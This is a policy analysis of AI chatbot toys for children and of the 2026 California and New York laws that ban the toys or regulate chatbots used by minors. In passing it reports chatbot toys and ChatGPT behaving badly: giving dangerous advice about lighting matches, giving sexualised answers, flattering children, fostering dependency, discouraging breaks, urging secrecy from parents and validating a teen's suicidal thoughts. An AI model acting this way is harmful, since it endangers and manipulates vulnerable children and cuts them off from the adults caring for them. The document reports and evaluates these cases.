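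*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) covers 76 children aged 7 to 9 in five American schools, who designed AI versions of toys they already owned. In a two-week, teacher-led workshop, each child uploaded a picture of a toy, gave it a job, a personality and rules, and then talked to it. Most children designed kind toys that helped people and followed rules about how to treat others. When talking to the toys, they most often tested whether the toy knew who it was and what else it knew. They also tested its abilities and memory and asked about its relationships.

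When a toy said something that did not fit, the children usually corrected it, persisted or tested it again. Some of the mistakes were deliberate, because teachers could make the system insert false facts so that children would practise spotting them. Few children went back to change a toy's settings, which is a problem for laws that rely on settings. If seven-year-olds who have just designed a toy argue with it instead of adjusting it, a younger child is unlikely to find a privacy control.

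There is less evidence about children under five, the group critics worry about most. The Cambridge study found that AI toys can misunderstand them. *If My Toy Could Talk* also cites work with younger children that found problems with taking turns in conversation, the toys' emotional responses and bringing the toys into pretend play, which is one of the main things small children do with toys. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers a rule of thumb that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy, and says that AI toys often break it.

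The toys have modest potential benefits. Common Sense Media found that they could spark a child's curiosity, put her name and ideas into a story, and handle simple requests such as a joke or an animal noise. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved the results of primary school pupils learning English as a foreign language. But they note that researchers want more systems built for particular lessons, while the toys run on general-purpose chatbots. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office, US senators told the FTC that sellers often claim educational benefits for which there is no evidence. The toys also make factual mistakes. Bondu, for example, wrongly answered a tester's question about the most common elements in the Milky Way.

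### What nobody has measured

The product tests show that a toy can fail, but not how often it fails with a child. The testers were adults who knew which topics to try and kept going until the toy failed. They tested only a few toys, and a software update can make a result out of date, as happened with Kumma within a year.

The studies with real children have the opposite weakness, because they were short and took place in a university or a classroom with adults nearby. Nobody has published a study of what happens when a lonely child talks to the same toy every night for a year. Murray and colleagues quote the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who testified to the US Senate that bots which interfere with the bond between a young child and her carers would have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". "Unknown" is well supported, but "likely" rests on theories about how children form attachments,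 not on studies of these toys.

Toy companies could fill part of this gap, because many store children's conversations. Bondu alone stored about 50,000 and left them open to strangers. Publishing them would breach children's privacy again, but a regulator could require companies to report how often their filters are triggered, how long children talk and how often a toy discourages a child from ending a conversation. Researchers could also study conversations with the permission of families and, where they are old enough, of the children themselves. Without such data, governments have to decide whether to ban a toy based on its worst known replies.

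### How makers, shops and governments responded

FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after the 2025 test and later returned with a safer bear. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", but its bunny failed again the following year. Curio defended its safeguards in an NPR story published by Michigan Public (2025) and encouraged parents to monitor conversations in its app. Miko told NPR that face recognition was optional and that images never left the robot. It has since said its robots do better than leading general-purpose models in its own safety tests. Mattel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, said the first resulting products would not be for children under 13.

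On 23 November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests had shown they were safe. They also wanted refunds for families who had already bought one. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings advertised a toy for children as young as three but gave its age range as 16 to 18, which suggests that sellers were trying to satisfy two sets of rules at once.

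Amazon first replied that sellers had to obey the law. On 2 December Fairplay reported that Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children, including those from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo. Brands now need advance approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few toys, still sold AI companions for adults, and had not explained how it would judge applications.

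Amazon removed good and bad performers alike. Miko's robots were taken down along with Alilo's bunny, although Miko says PIRG's 2026 report named it as having the most consistent safeguards. Amazon may have been right to stop all sales first and check later, since there was no agreed test for which toys were safe. But unless it publishes its requirements, parents will not know what its approval means, and careful makers will not know what to change. The removals also do not affect toys already in children's homes.

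Walmart and Macy's had made similar moves about two weeks earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks internet-connected children's toys that do not meet its certification requirements. Fairplay said that eBay had not yet followed Amazon.

In the UK, the news site Byline Times reported on 6 November 2026 that at least 28 AI toys were on sale without evidence of safety testing. They included the toddlers' bunny that gave sexualised answers, which the government, Amazon and eBay began to investigate. Giella reported that J. Paul Wright, who co-leads the British campaign group Alliance 4 Children, praised Amazon for acting where most governments had not and complained that ministers had not yet used their powers. Wright may have meant the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets ministers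 write new product safety rules without passing another act. New York and California have gone further by passing temporary bans.

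## California and New York: temporary bans on chatbot toys

The California and New York bans apply regardless of a toy's safeguards. California's SB 867, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, keeps toys with companion chatbots off the market until 1 January 2031. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 because new Californian laws normally start in January unless lawmakers declare them urgent. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026. It runs for five years from 22 February 2027, after the Christmas shopping season. Both moratoriums will expire unless lawmakers renew them. Families can keep the toys they already own, whereas the German regulator told parents to destroy their Cayla dolls.

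### What California bans

SB 867 adds one prohibition to California's 2025 companion chatbot act. Nobody may manufacture, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possess one with intent to sell or exchange it, or offer one to a retailer. An older California law bans the same acts for toys contaminated with toxic substances. Breaking that law is a misdemeanor, whereas SB 867 is enforced only through civil suits.

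A toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Under the 2025 act, a chatbot counts as a companion chatbot only if it gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet the user's social needs. The definition then lists human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions, after the words "including by". If these are requirements, a toy that forgets everything between conversations may be legal, but if they are only examples of ways to meet social needs, a friendly toy with no memory may still be illegal. The act also does not define "interaction", which could mean a whole conversation or a single exchange within one.

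Three kinds of system are exempt:

- bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service, research or technical help
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions.

The last condition for speakers is hard to meet if courts read it literally, because jokes and bedtime stories are meant to stir a child's emotions, and Alexa already tells both. A speaker that fails the condition is illegal only if it also meets the main definition of a companion chatbot and is a toy.

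Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, damages and reasonable legal fees. The act does not give this power to a regulator. A child who burns herself after a toy bear explains how to light matches has plainly suffered an injury. It is less clear whether a parent was injured by paying $99 for a bear that was illegal to sell but never said anything harmful. If courts accept the price as an injury, every buyer could claim at least $1,000, and a seller of 10,000 bears could face claims of $10 million. If they do not, few people will be able to sue until a toy has hurt someone.

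According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to make retailers liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy. The final text contains no such limit, so a shop that believed a supplier's assurances can still be held liable. The ban applies to any "person", so as worded it also covers a parent who sells a child's outgrown robot online.

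### From 12 to 18 to 16

Senator Steve Padilla's draft bill, the California Senate's *An act to add and repeal Chapter 22.6.5* (2025), covered toys for children aged 12 or under, but his office's press release announcing the bill described a ban on toys for under-18s. An amendment in February 2026 raised the bill's age limit to match the press release.

The higher limit drew objections. The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against what it sees as excessive litigation, argued that the definition could cover interactive products not normally considered toys. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the bill went well beyond existing toy safety standards and could cover tutoring tools and learning platforms.

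The Assembly amended the bill on 13 and 27 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). The version it passed covered toys for under-16s, added the word "physical", and replaced "designed or intended by the manufacturer" with "designed, marketed, or manufactured". Adding "physical" takes most apps out of the ban. Adding "marketed" makes it harder for a company to use pictures of toddlers to sell a toy bear and then say that the bear was meant for adults. The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1, and the Senate passed it without opposition.

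The limit of 16 still fits poorly with the rules for other chatbots. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from 13, so a fourteen-year-old in California may talk to it, but no shop may sell a robot made for her age group that talks in much the same way. Governor Newsom was willing to ban chatbot toys, but he had vetoed a wider restriction in 2025. According to the California Legislature's analysis, that bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm or violence.

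### What New York bans

New York's law covers a narrower age range. It applies to a "children's toy" as defined in federal law, which means a consumer product that its maker designed or intended for children of 12 or younger to play with. Congress wrote that definition for a ban on certain plastic softeners. Under federal law, a product's intended age depends on the maker's own statements, the packaging and advertising, and how consumers generally see the product. A label counts only if it is reasonable, so labelling toys for three-year-olds as suitable for ages 16 to 18, as some Amazon sellers did, would not exempt them.

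The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a chatbot toy as one with an "AI companion" embedded in it or integrated with it. The term "AI companion" is defined in a law that took effect on 5 November 2025, which The Business Council of New York State discusses in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reported that Hochul was concerned at the time about products that simulate human relationships, such as AI friends and romantic partners, and about teenagers who use them for emotional support.

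New York's 2025 law defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations and preferences to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal matters. The definition joins these three behaviours with "and", so a toy that does only two of them seems to be legal. California's wording, "including by", leaves much less room for this argument.

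A maker could therefore try to sell in New York by removing the toy's memory. Removing the emotional questions would be harder, because a language model writes a new reply each time and the maker cannot be sure that the model will never ask a quiet child whether she is sad.

New York's ban covers manufacturing, exchanging, distributing, selling and holding for sale. The state attorney general can ask a court to stop an offender and impose civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, without proving that anyone has been hurt. Families cannot sue under this law, whereas in California they can sue but have to show an injury.

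It is unclear whether New York can enforce the ban against shops. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, reported that the law applies to online and physical retailers, and the prohibition covers any person or company that sells a chatbot toy. But the enforcement clause allows the attorney general to sue only an "operator", which the law defines as someone who operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. The original bill would have allowed a suit against any person or company that broke the law. A court might decide that a shop "provides" the chatbot by selling the toy. Or it might conclude that lawmakers narrowed the clause on purpose, in which case only the companies behind the toys would face penalties. The word "provides" could conceivably also cover a model provider such as OpenAI, although the provider would reply that it supplies a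 general model, which the toy company turned into a companion.

The New York State Senate's original bill of March 2026 would have combined the ban with research. Four state officials, including the attorney general and the commissioner of mental health, would have had four years to report on the toys' educational value, their effects at different stages of development, and whether children became dependent on them. They would also have examined whether parents use parental controls, and the implications of tools that tell parents about a child's behaviour or personality. Few official inquiries have considered that last question.

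The law's final text does not require a study, although the sponsor's press release, *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2026), still described a task force that would investigate the toys during the ban. The agencies may do this work anyway, but lawmakers could reach 2032 with little more evidence than they have now.

### Five products under the two laws

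The table applies both laws to five imaginary products. Courts have not yet interpreted either ban, so these are readings of the wording.

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Talking bear for ages three and up, with a memory | Illegal to sell | Illegal to sell if it also asks unprompted emotional questions and talks about personal matters |
| Children's smart speaker that remembers past chats | Unclear, mainly because it may not be for "play" | Unclear for the same reason |
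| Home robot for the whole family | Probably illegal if the maker markets it for children's play | Depends on the label, the advertising and how buyers see it |
| Tablet app with a cartoon friend | Legal, because an app is not a physical product | Probably legal |
| Toy that runs its language model offline | Illegal if it is a companion chatbot | Illegal if it is an AI companion |

Both legislatures had the talking bear in mind. A bear that greets a girl by name, remembers Monday's swimming lesson and asks whether she was scared breaks both laws. If the company deleted each conversation when she put the bear down, New York's definition would no longer cover it, and California's might not. But the bear could still tell her where her parents keep the matches. Miko 3, for example, remembered almost nothing and still gave dangerous advice. Both definitions are about relationships, while much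 of the evidence that lawmakers cited was about dangerous and sexual answers. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists such answers among its reasons for the moratorium.

An owl-shaped speaker sold for children's bedrooms will tell stories, play games, set alarms and answer homework questions. Its memory takes it outside California's exemption for speakers, so the maker's remaining defence would be that the owl is a household device and not something for use in play. A court could consider the company's advertising, and an advertisement showing two children giggling at the owl would weaken that defence. New York's toy ban has no special exemption for speakers, so there the maker would have to argue that the owl is not a toy or that it lacks one of the three features of an AI companion.

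California's definition does not say whether children must be a product's main or only audience, so it is unclear how it applies to family robots. A broad reading covers a robot that the maker advertises both for reminding a grandfather to take his pills and for playing hide-and-seek with his grandson, while a narrow reading covers only products whose main users are under 16. The Civil Justice Association's complaint about vague boundaries is strongest here. A cautious company would remove children from its advertising, but it could still sell the robot to the same families, whose children could play with it.

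The app is outside California's ban because it is software, but the ban's limits are unclear. A toy company might sell a tablet in a padded rabbit case with the cartoon friend already installed. The tablet is a physical product for children's play, and it "includes" the chatbot. The Cayla doll's answers, by contrast, came through an app on a parent's phone. A modern Cayla might not "include" a companion chatbot in California, whereas New York's phrase "integrated with" would cover it more comfortably. New York also has rules for plain apps. According to Hughes, Hochul signed a law in October that bans chatbot features that foster emotional dependency in children.

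Neither law mentions an internet connection, although the New York sponsor's press release described the toys as connecting to the internet. Both laws therefore ban a bear that keeps its language model and memory on its own chip, as well as one that sends every word to a server. This is odd from a privacy standpoint, because an offline bear would give strangers no database to break into, which is why the British Children's code does not cover it. An offline bear would also keep talking if its maker went bankrupt, whereas Moxie was going to stop. But a model small enough to fit in a toy may make more mistakes, and the company could not correct them remotely. The bans also address emotional attachment, which children can form to an offline toy.

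Updates create a problem for all five products. Children Now (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored SB 867, warned in its fact sheet on the bill that updates can change a toy's behaviour after purchase and that one flaw could affect millions of children at once. Yet California's law applies to making and selling, and a company could sell a robot that only dances, with no chatbot, and later send it an update that lets it chat. New York's ban on distribution might cover the update if sending software to a robot counts as distributing a chatbot toy. In either state, a judge who thought the company had planned the update from the start would have good reason to find against it.

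### The case for waiting

Toy safety law ordinarily works by testing products against standards. The Toy Association, which represents American toy makers, told NPR that toys from responsible companies must meet more than 100 federal safety standards and tests, as Michigan Public reported. Those standards cover hazards such as paint, magnets and small parts, but no federal standard covers what a toy says to a child.

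The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that would normally write a safety standard for chatbot toys, has declined to do so. In January 2026 three senators wrote to the agency about AI in toys. *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), an article on a law firm's blog about consumer products, reports that acting chairman Peter Feldman told them on 13 February that the agency was neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. Feldman took the same position in a speech at the industry's annual Toy Fair, published as CPSC's *Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission*. He said that extending the agency's powers to such hazards would risk exceeding the limits Congress had set, and that COPPA and existing product law already provided mature frameworks.

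Feldman also excluded physical harm that a product's "physical characteristics or operation" do not directly cause. The CPSC can act if a bear's battery burns a child. But if a child burns herself after the bear explains how to light a match, the agency could say that the bear operated normally and that its words caused the harm. Feldman's description of the CPSC as "not a content regulator" suggests that it would.

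Supporters argue that AI toys reached shops before anyone had agreed how to test them. In their view, a ban prevents harm during the years it takes to write a standard and gives toy makers a reason to help write one, because they cannot sell until lawmakers are satisfied. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, argued that children should not be the testing ground for AI companions. The New York sponsor also raised privacy concerns. In February 2026, two US senators identified a public website from which anyone could download thousands of pieces of data about Miko's interactions with particular children.

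Some of the supporters' evidence comes from other products and older children. Padilla's statement in favour of SB 867 cited the death of Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an online service of the kind the bill leaves on the market. The paediatricians cited a survey in which 33% of young people used AI companions for social interaction and 12% for emotional or mental health support. That survey covered teenagers' use of chatbots, not the effects of chatbot toys on small children. The supporters can reasonably answer that small children are likely to be more vulnerable than teenagers, and that nobody should need proof of harm before delaying a product.

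Their case is weaker on what happens during the delay. Padilla said the pause would let safety rules catch up, but SB 867 does not instruct any agency to write them. California might be able to borrow from Europe's rules, which will require toy makers to assess mental health risks starting in August 2030, five months before the Californian ban ends.

### The case against

Neither state exempts a company that builds careful filters, deletes its recordings and lets parents switch off the toy's memory. Reason Foundation argues that this removes the incentive to compete on safety, since no level of safety makes the product legal. It also points out that California's existing toy law identifies particular hazards and holds companies to standards rather than banning whole categories.

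This argument is partly right. The bans will remove the commercial reward for making safer toys in two of the largest American markets, but makers can still sell in the other 48 states and the rest of the world, so they have some reason to improve their toys. Companies also learn from seeing how families use their products, and Reason Foundation expects a ban to limit what they can contribute to a future standard. It thinks lawmakers will face the same decision in 2031, after four years of underinvestment by the industry.

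The Toy Association opposes moratoriums and supports a study instead, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). New York's original bill included both a study and a ban, but the final law kept only the ban. In March 2026, the association announced that it was preparing voluntary AI guidelines with its members and outside lawyers (The Toy Association, *AI in Toys*, 2026). Its older *Statement on Internet Connected Toys* was mainly about privacy and praised the FTC for tolerating voice recordings that companies promptly delete. Guidelines would be useful to parents if the association published test results for each toy, but it has no power over sellers that are not members.

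A ban on toys does not stop children from talking to AI. A ten-year-old who cannot have a talking robot may use the family tablet to talk to a general chatbot that was not designed for children and may have no information about her age. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. It is much less likely for a three-year-old, who will probably get an ordinary teddy bear instead. The risk that children will switch to general chatbots is therefore a better argument against California's age limit of 16 than against a ban for the youngest children.

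Both laws would be hard to enforce against foreign sellers. When Senator Tammy Duckworth's office published *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* in March 2026, a search for "AI toys" on Amazon produced over 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999. Not all of these would have been chatbots, but the number gives an idea of how many sellers there are. A Californian parent could easily sue a shop in Los Angeles, but would struggle to collect $1,000 from a company in Shenzhen that posts the toy directly. New York's attorney general would have the same trouble collecting a $15,000 daily penalty. The ban on manufacture also puts local firms at a disadvantage, because a company cannot build its robots in California even for customers in Texas, while a foreign competitor can still supply them. Since most toys are made abroad, this will affect few companies.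 Amazon's decision to remove most children's AI toys probably does more to keep out imports than either law can on its own.

The bans may deprive children of some real benefits, though these are uncertain. Duckworth and Gillibrand's letter asking the FTC to investigate toy companies accepted that language models might help children learn in carefully planned uses. The state Senate privacy committee's analysis of SB 867 says that chatbots at their best can improve social skills, support learning and ease loneliness, though it was describing chatbots in general. The paediatricians assured lawmakers that the bill does not prohibit educational technology, but its wording does not fully support them, because it has no exemption for education. A plush owl that teaches a boy to read, encourages him like a friend and remembers which words he finds difficult would very likely count as a toy with a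 companion chatbot.

A parent who has read all the test results and still wants the owl cannot buy it from a shop in either state. The bans take this choice away from parents of children with speech delays as well as from parents who would have left a toddler alone with the toy. Safety laws often limit parents' choices in the same way to prevent choking, but in that case the government knows how large a part a small child can swallow.

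### Approval before sale, and rules on behaviour

A Maryland bill, the AI Toy Safety Act, would have regulated AI toys instead of banning them, but it died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

A state could require each company to show an independent body that its toy is safe before selling it. Safe toys could then reach the market, and unsafe ones could be caught before sale. This would require a body with the expertise, a test with a pass mark, and a rule on when an update cancels the approval, none of which exists yet. The pass mark is hard to set because a toy can answer the same question well ten times and badly the next, so the tester has to decide how many conversations to hold and how many failures to allow. A state could also keep its ban but exempt any toy that passes. Neither California nor New York included such an exemption, which would answer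 most of Reason Foundation's objection.

Other states regulate how chatbots behave, whatever they are built into. By June 2026, at least ten states had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar systems that year (The Toy Association, *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update*, 2026). According to the association's March summary, Oregon's law restricts chatbots from simulating emotional dependence and bans rewards that encourage use. Washington's requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to AI and restricts attempts to isolate the user from family. The association thinks these rules could apply to toys. If they do, Miko's virtual gems for daily visits would be a problem in Oregon, though the robot itself would stay legal. Rules of this kind suit older children better than toddlers, because an hourly reminder that a toy bear is a computer means little to a child who believes the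 bear is real.

Congressman Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced the federal AI Children's Toy Safety Act in April 2026. It would ban the manufacture, import, sale and distribution of children's toys and childcare articles that incorporate an AI chatbot (Office of Congressman Blake Moore, *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, 2026). Existing federal law defines a childcare article as something that helps a child of three or under to sleep, feed or teethe, so the bill could cover a talking night-light that the state laws might miss. The import ban matters more, because customs officers can stop a container at a port, whereas California has to rely on someone suing after the toy has arrived. Congress has not passed the bill.

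### Could Washington override the bans?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Governor Hochul signed New York's law on developers of the most powerful AI models shortly afterwards, as *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI* recounts. In March 2026, the White House released a framework for Congress. According to the Toy Association's summary, it aims to avoid a patchwork of state rules but also to strengthen protections for minors and let states deal with local concerns. Congress has not enacted it.

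Toy bans are more likely than most state AI laws to survive federal preemption. The 2025 order proposed a national law that would not override state laws on child safety. New York passed its ban almost unanimously, and California's had support from both parties. Moore's bill shows that some Republicans in Congress want to go further.

Existing product law could also have threatened the state bans, because states generally cannot set a different standard for a risk of injury that a federal safety standard already covers. But Feldman has said that psychological harm is outside the CPSC's authority, so there is no federal standard for the bans to conflict with.

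The First Amendment is probably the more serious risk. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that the state had not shown that they directly harm children. A toy maker could argue that the thin evidence on talking bears does not show direct harm either, and that the video game law at least let parents buy the games themselves. California would answer that SB 867 does not single out any topic or opinion, and that a bear's improvised replies are not a company's speech the way a finished game is. If a court accepted that the replies are speech, the state would need much better evidence of harm than it had when it passed the ban.

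## California's chatbot law for minors: what parents are told and what a child may keep private

Neither toy ban stops a child from opening a chatbot on the family tablet. On the day he signed California's ban, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which regulates companion chatbots that talk to anyone under 18. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide in 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill.

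Parents in that position would have wanted to know what their son was typing. But teenagers often confide in a chatbot because their parents won't hear about it. The law is a compromise between these interests, and lawmakers changed it considerably before passing it.

### From a reminder every three hours to a two-hour day

California's first chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), gave parents no role. It requires every companion chatbot company to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and direct encouragement to have sex. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis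 referrals they made.

SB 1119 replaces the duties towards known minors with a much longer list. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child's account must start with the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications switched off. Each session is limited to one hour, and the daily limit is two hours across all of one company's chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Parents can also block the chatbot until the child turns 16.

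The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child can move to another company's chatbot after two hours. It also covers homework. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill would cover general assistants that a 17-year-old uses for school, and the final text still covers them. A parent can raise the limit, but it stays at two hours for a teenager whose parents will not link an account.

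From July 2027 a company must also write an assessment of the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy and illegal discrimination. The company must reduce the risks it finds and publish a child safety policy. An independent auditor must check its compliance by 2029 and every two years after that, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers nearly every maker of AI toys.

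The law lists 14 things that a company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from doing with a child. They include simulating romantic interest, claiming to feel emotions, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks and telling the child to hide the chatbot from parents. Miko 3 did several of these things in tests. The toy ban will stop new sales of such robots in California, but a company that keeps its servers running for robots that children there already have is still making a chatbot available in the state. SB 1119 should therefore apply to those robots if they meet the definition of a companion chatbot.

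Companies must either find out each user's age or treat everyone as a child, except that a parent's settings can change once the company knows the user is an adult. Most will probably rely on a signal from the phone or computer. Under another California law, a parent who sets up a device for a child will be able to enter the child's age, and the device will tell apps which of four age bands the user is in. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) notes that a company that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. For children under 13, the signal would probably also give the company the actual knowledge that triggers COPPA. But the signal describes the device's main user, so a nine-year-old who borrows her mother's tablet will look like an adult.

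The old duties also seem to end before the new ones begin. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect, normally 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. For six months, California will not require a break reminder. A bill that would have kept and tightened the old rules stalled on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). The practical effect may be small, because companies have already built the reminders and have little reason to remove them for six months.

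Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. An earlier draft also allowed punitive damages. A mother who discovers that a chatbot flirted with her daughter but caused no serious distress would have to rely on a prosecutor to take up the case.

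### When a company has to tell a parent

Under the June version of the bill, a company had to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed a substantial risk of any of the listed harms. The rule covered only harms caused by the chatbot, but these could be financial or emotional as well as physical.

The signed law is much narrower. The company must first determine that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. It must then do at least one of two things. It can notify the linked parent as soon as practicable, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child it is doing so. Or it can connect the child directly to 988, the American crisis line, or an equivalent. *A Victory for Children*, the California State Senate's press release, lists notice to parents among the bill's requirements, but the company may choose the crisis line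 and never contact the parent.

The law imposes a firmer duty when a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The company must then notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The Raines' lawsuit depended on such records. This duty has no exception for a parent who might hurt the child, although a company could perhaps argue that notifying such a parent is not practicable.

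The word "imminent" will prevent many alerts and delay the others. According to the committee, Adam Raine's conversations lasted several months. A company that waited for an imminent threat might have alerted his parents only at the end. The June draft would have supported an earlier warning.

SB 1119 doesn't require companies to show parents any conversations. It defines parental controls as features such as usage limits, feature restrictions "or transparency tools", and lets the company choose. But it preserves parents' existing right to request a child's personal information under California's general privacy law, which covers larger businesses. A father who gets an alert that omits his son's words might therefore be able to get the whole conversation by filing a request, and the law gives the son no way to object.

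### New York's different answer

New York's chatbot law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, starts on 1 January 2027. It bans companies from offering users under 18 twelve features that it defines as "unsafe". The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation by text or audio, so it should apply to ChatGPT, Alexa+ and talking toys already in homes. Companies must treat every user as a minor until they have checked the user's age.

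| | California, SB 1119 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on; from 16, it may be on by default with safeguards | No use of personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before |
| Time limits | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | None |
| Telling a parent about a crisis | One of two permitted responses | No rule |
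| Secrecy | Chatbot must not tell a child to hide its use | Chatbot must not encourage secrecy about conversations |
| Who can sue | Prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | The attorney general |

California lets parents decide whether a chatbot should remember their child's troubles, while New York bans chatbots from using sensitive information about any minor's health. New York's rule protects teenagers whose parents would turn the memory on. But a chatbot that cannot use what a girl said earlier about food is less likely to notice that she has an eating disorder. California's definition of memory leaves out information needed for a child's safety, and New York's text has no such exception. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Hochul said chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health, but the text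 bans using the information, not storing it.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and have a company destroy models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down.

The bans are broad enough to cause trouble for well-meaning companies. A chatbot may not ask minors unprompted questions about their emotions that go beyond a direct response to what they said. If a boy writes that he failed an exam, "How are you feeling about it?" could be unlawful, although a good teacher would ask it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear.

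### Whose right is it?

Under Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, parents guide children in exercising their own rights, in a way that fits the child's evolving capacities. Article 16 includes privacy in correspondence among those rights. On this view, reading a four-year-old's conversations with a toy bear is part of a parent's responsibility, but that responsibility shrinks each year, and a parent needs a much better reason to read a fifteen-year-old's conversations.

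The UN committee that oversees the convention applied these articles to technology in its General Comment 25 of 2021, which interprets the convention but does not bind courts. The committee said digital surveillance of children should not be routine or indiscriminate, and should not happen without the child's knowledge, or the parent's if the child is very young. Parents' own monitoring should be "proportionate and in accordance with the child's evolving capacities". The committee also warned that monitoring tools can stop a child from reaching a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It said children should not need a parent's consent to use counselling services.

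COPPA, by contrast, gives the rights of access and deletion to the parent, not the child. This is easier to defend for small children, who cannot judge what a company will do with their words and need someone to act for them, than for a twelve-year-old who has asked a chatbot about her parents' divorce. She could not rely on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in an American court, because the United States has not ratified it.

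The best argument for oversight is that parents cannot help with a danger they know nothing about. At the signing in New York, Hochul read from a letter by a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he intended to harm himself. In a RAND study of people aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had used AI chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). But some young people would tell no one if they knew a parent would read every word, so whether oversight makes a child safer depends partly on how children respond to it.

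### What monitoring does to what parents know

In the closest study of recording toys, *Toys That Listen* (2017), McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues observed and interviewed only nine pairs of parents and children as they used Hello Barbie and a talking dinosaur, CogniToys Dino. The children often did not know that other people might be able to hear what they said to the toy. A parent who reads a log of these conversations learns things the child chose to tell only the toy.

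In *Parental Monitoring* (2000), Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in Sweden and their parents. Psychologists had long found that children whose parents knew more about their lives got into less trouble, and had credited the parents' supervision. Stattin and Kerr found that most of this knowledge came from children volunteering it, and that this source was also the most closely linked to good behaviour. The survey could not show whether openness caused good behaviour or resulted from it, since a teenager with nothing to hide will find it easier to talk.

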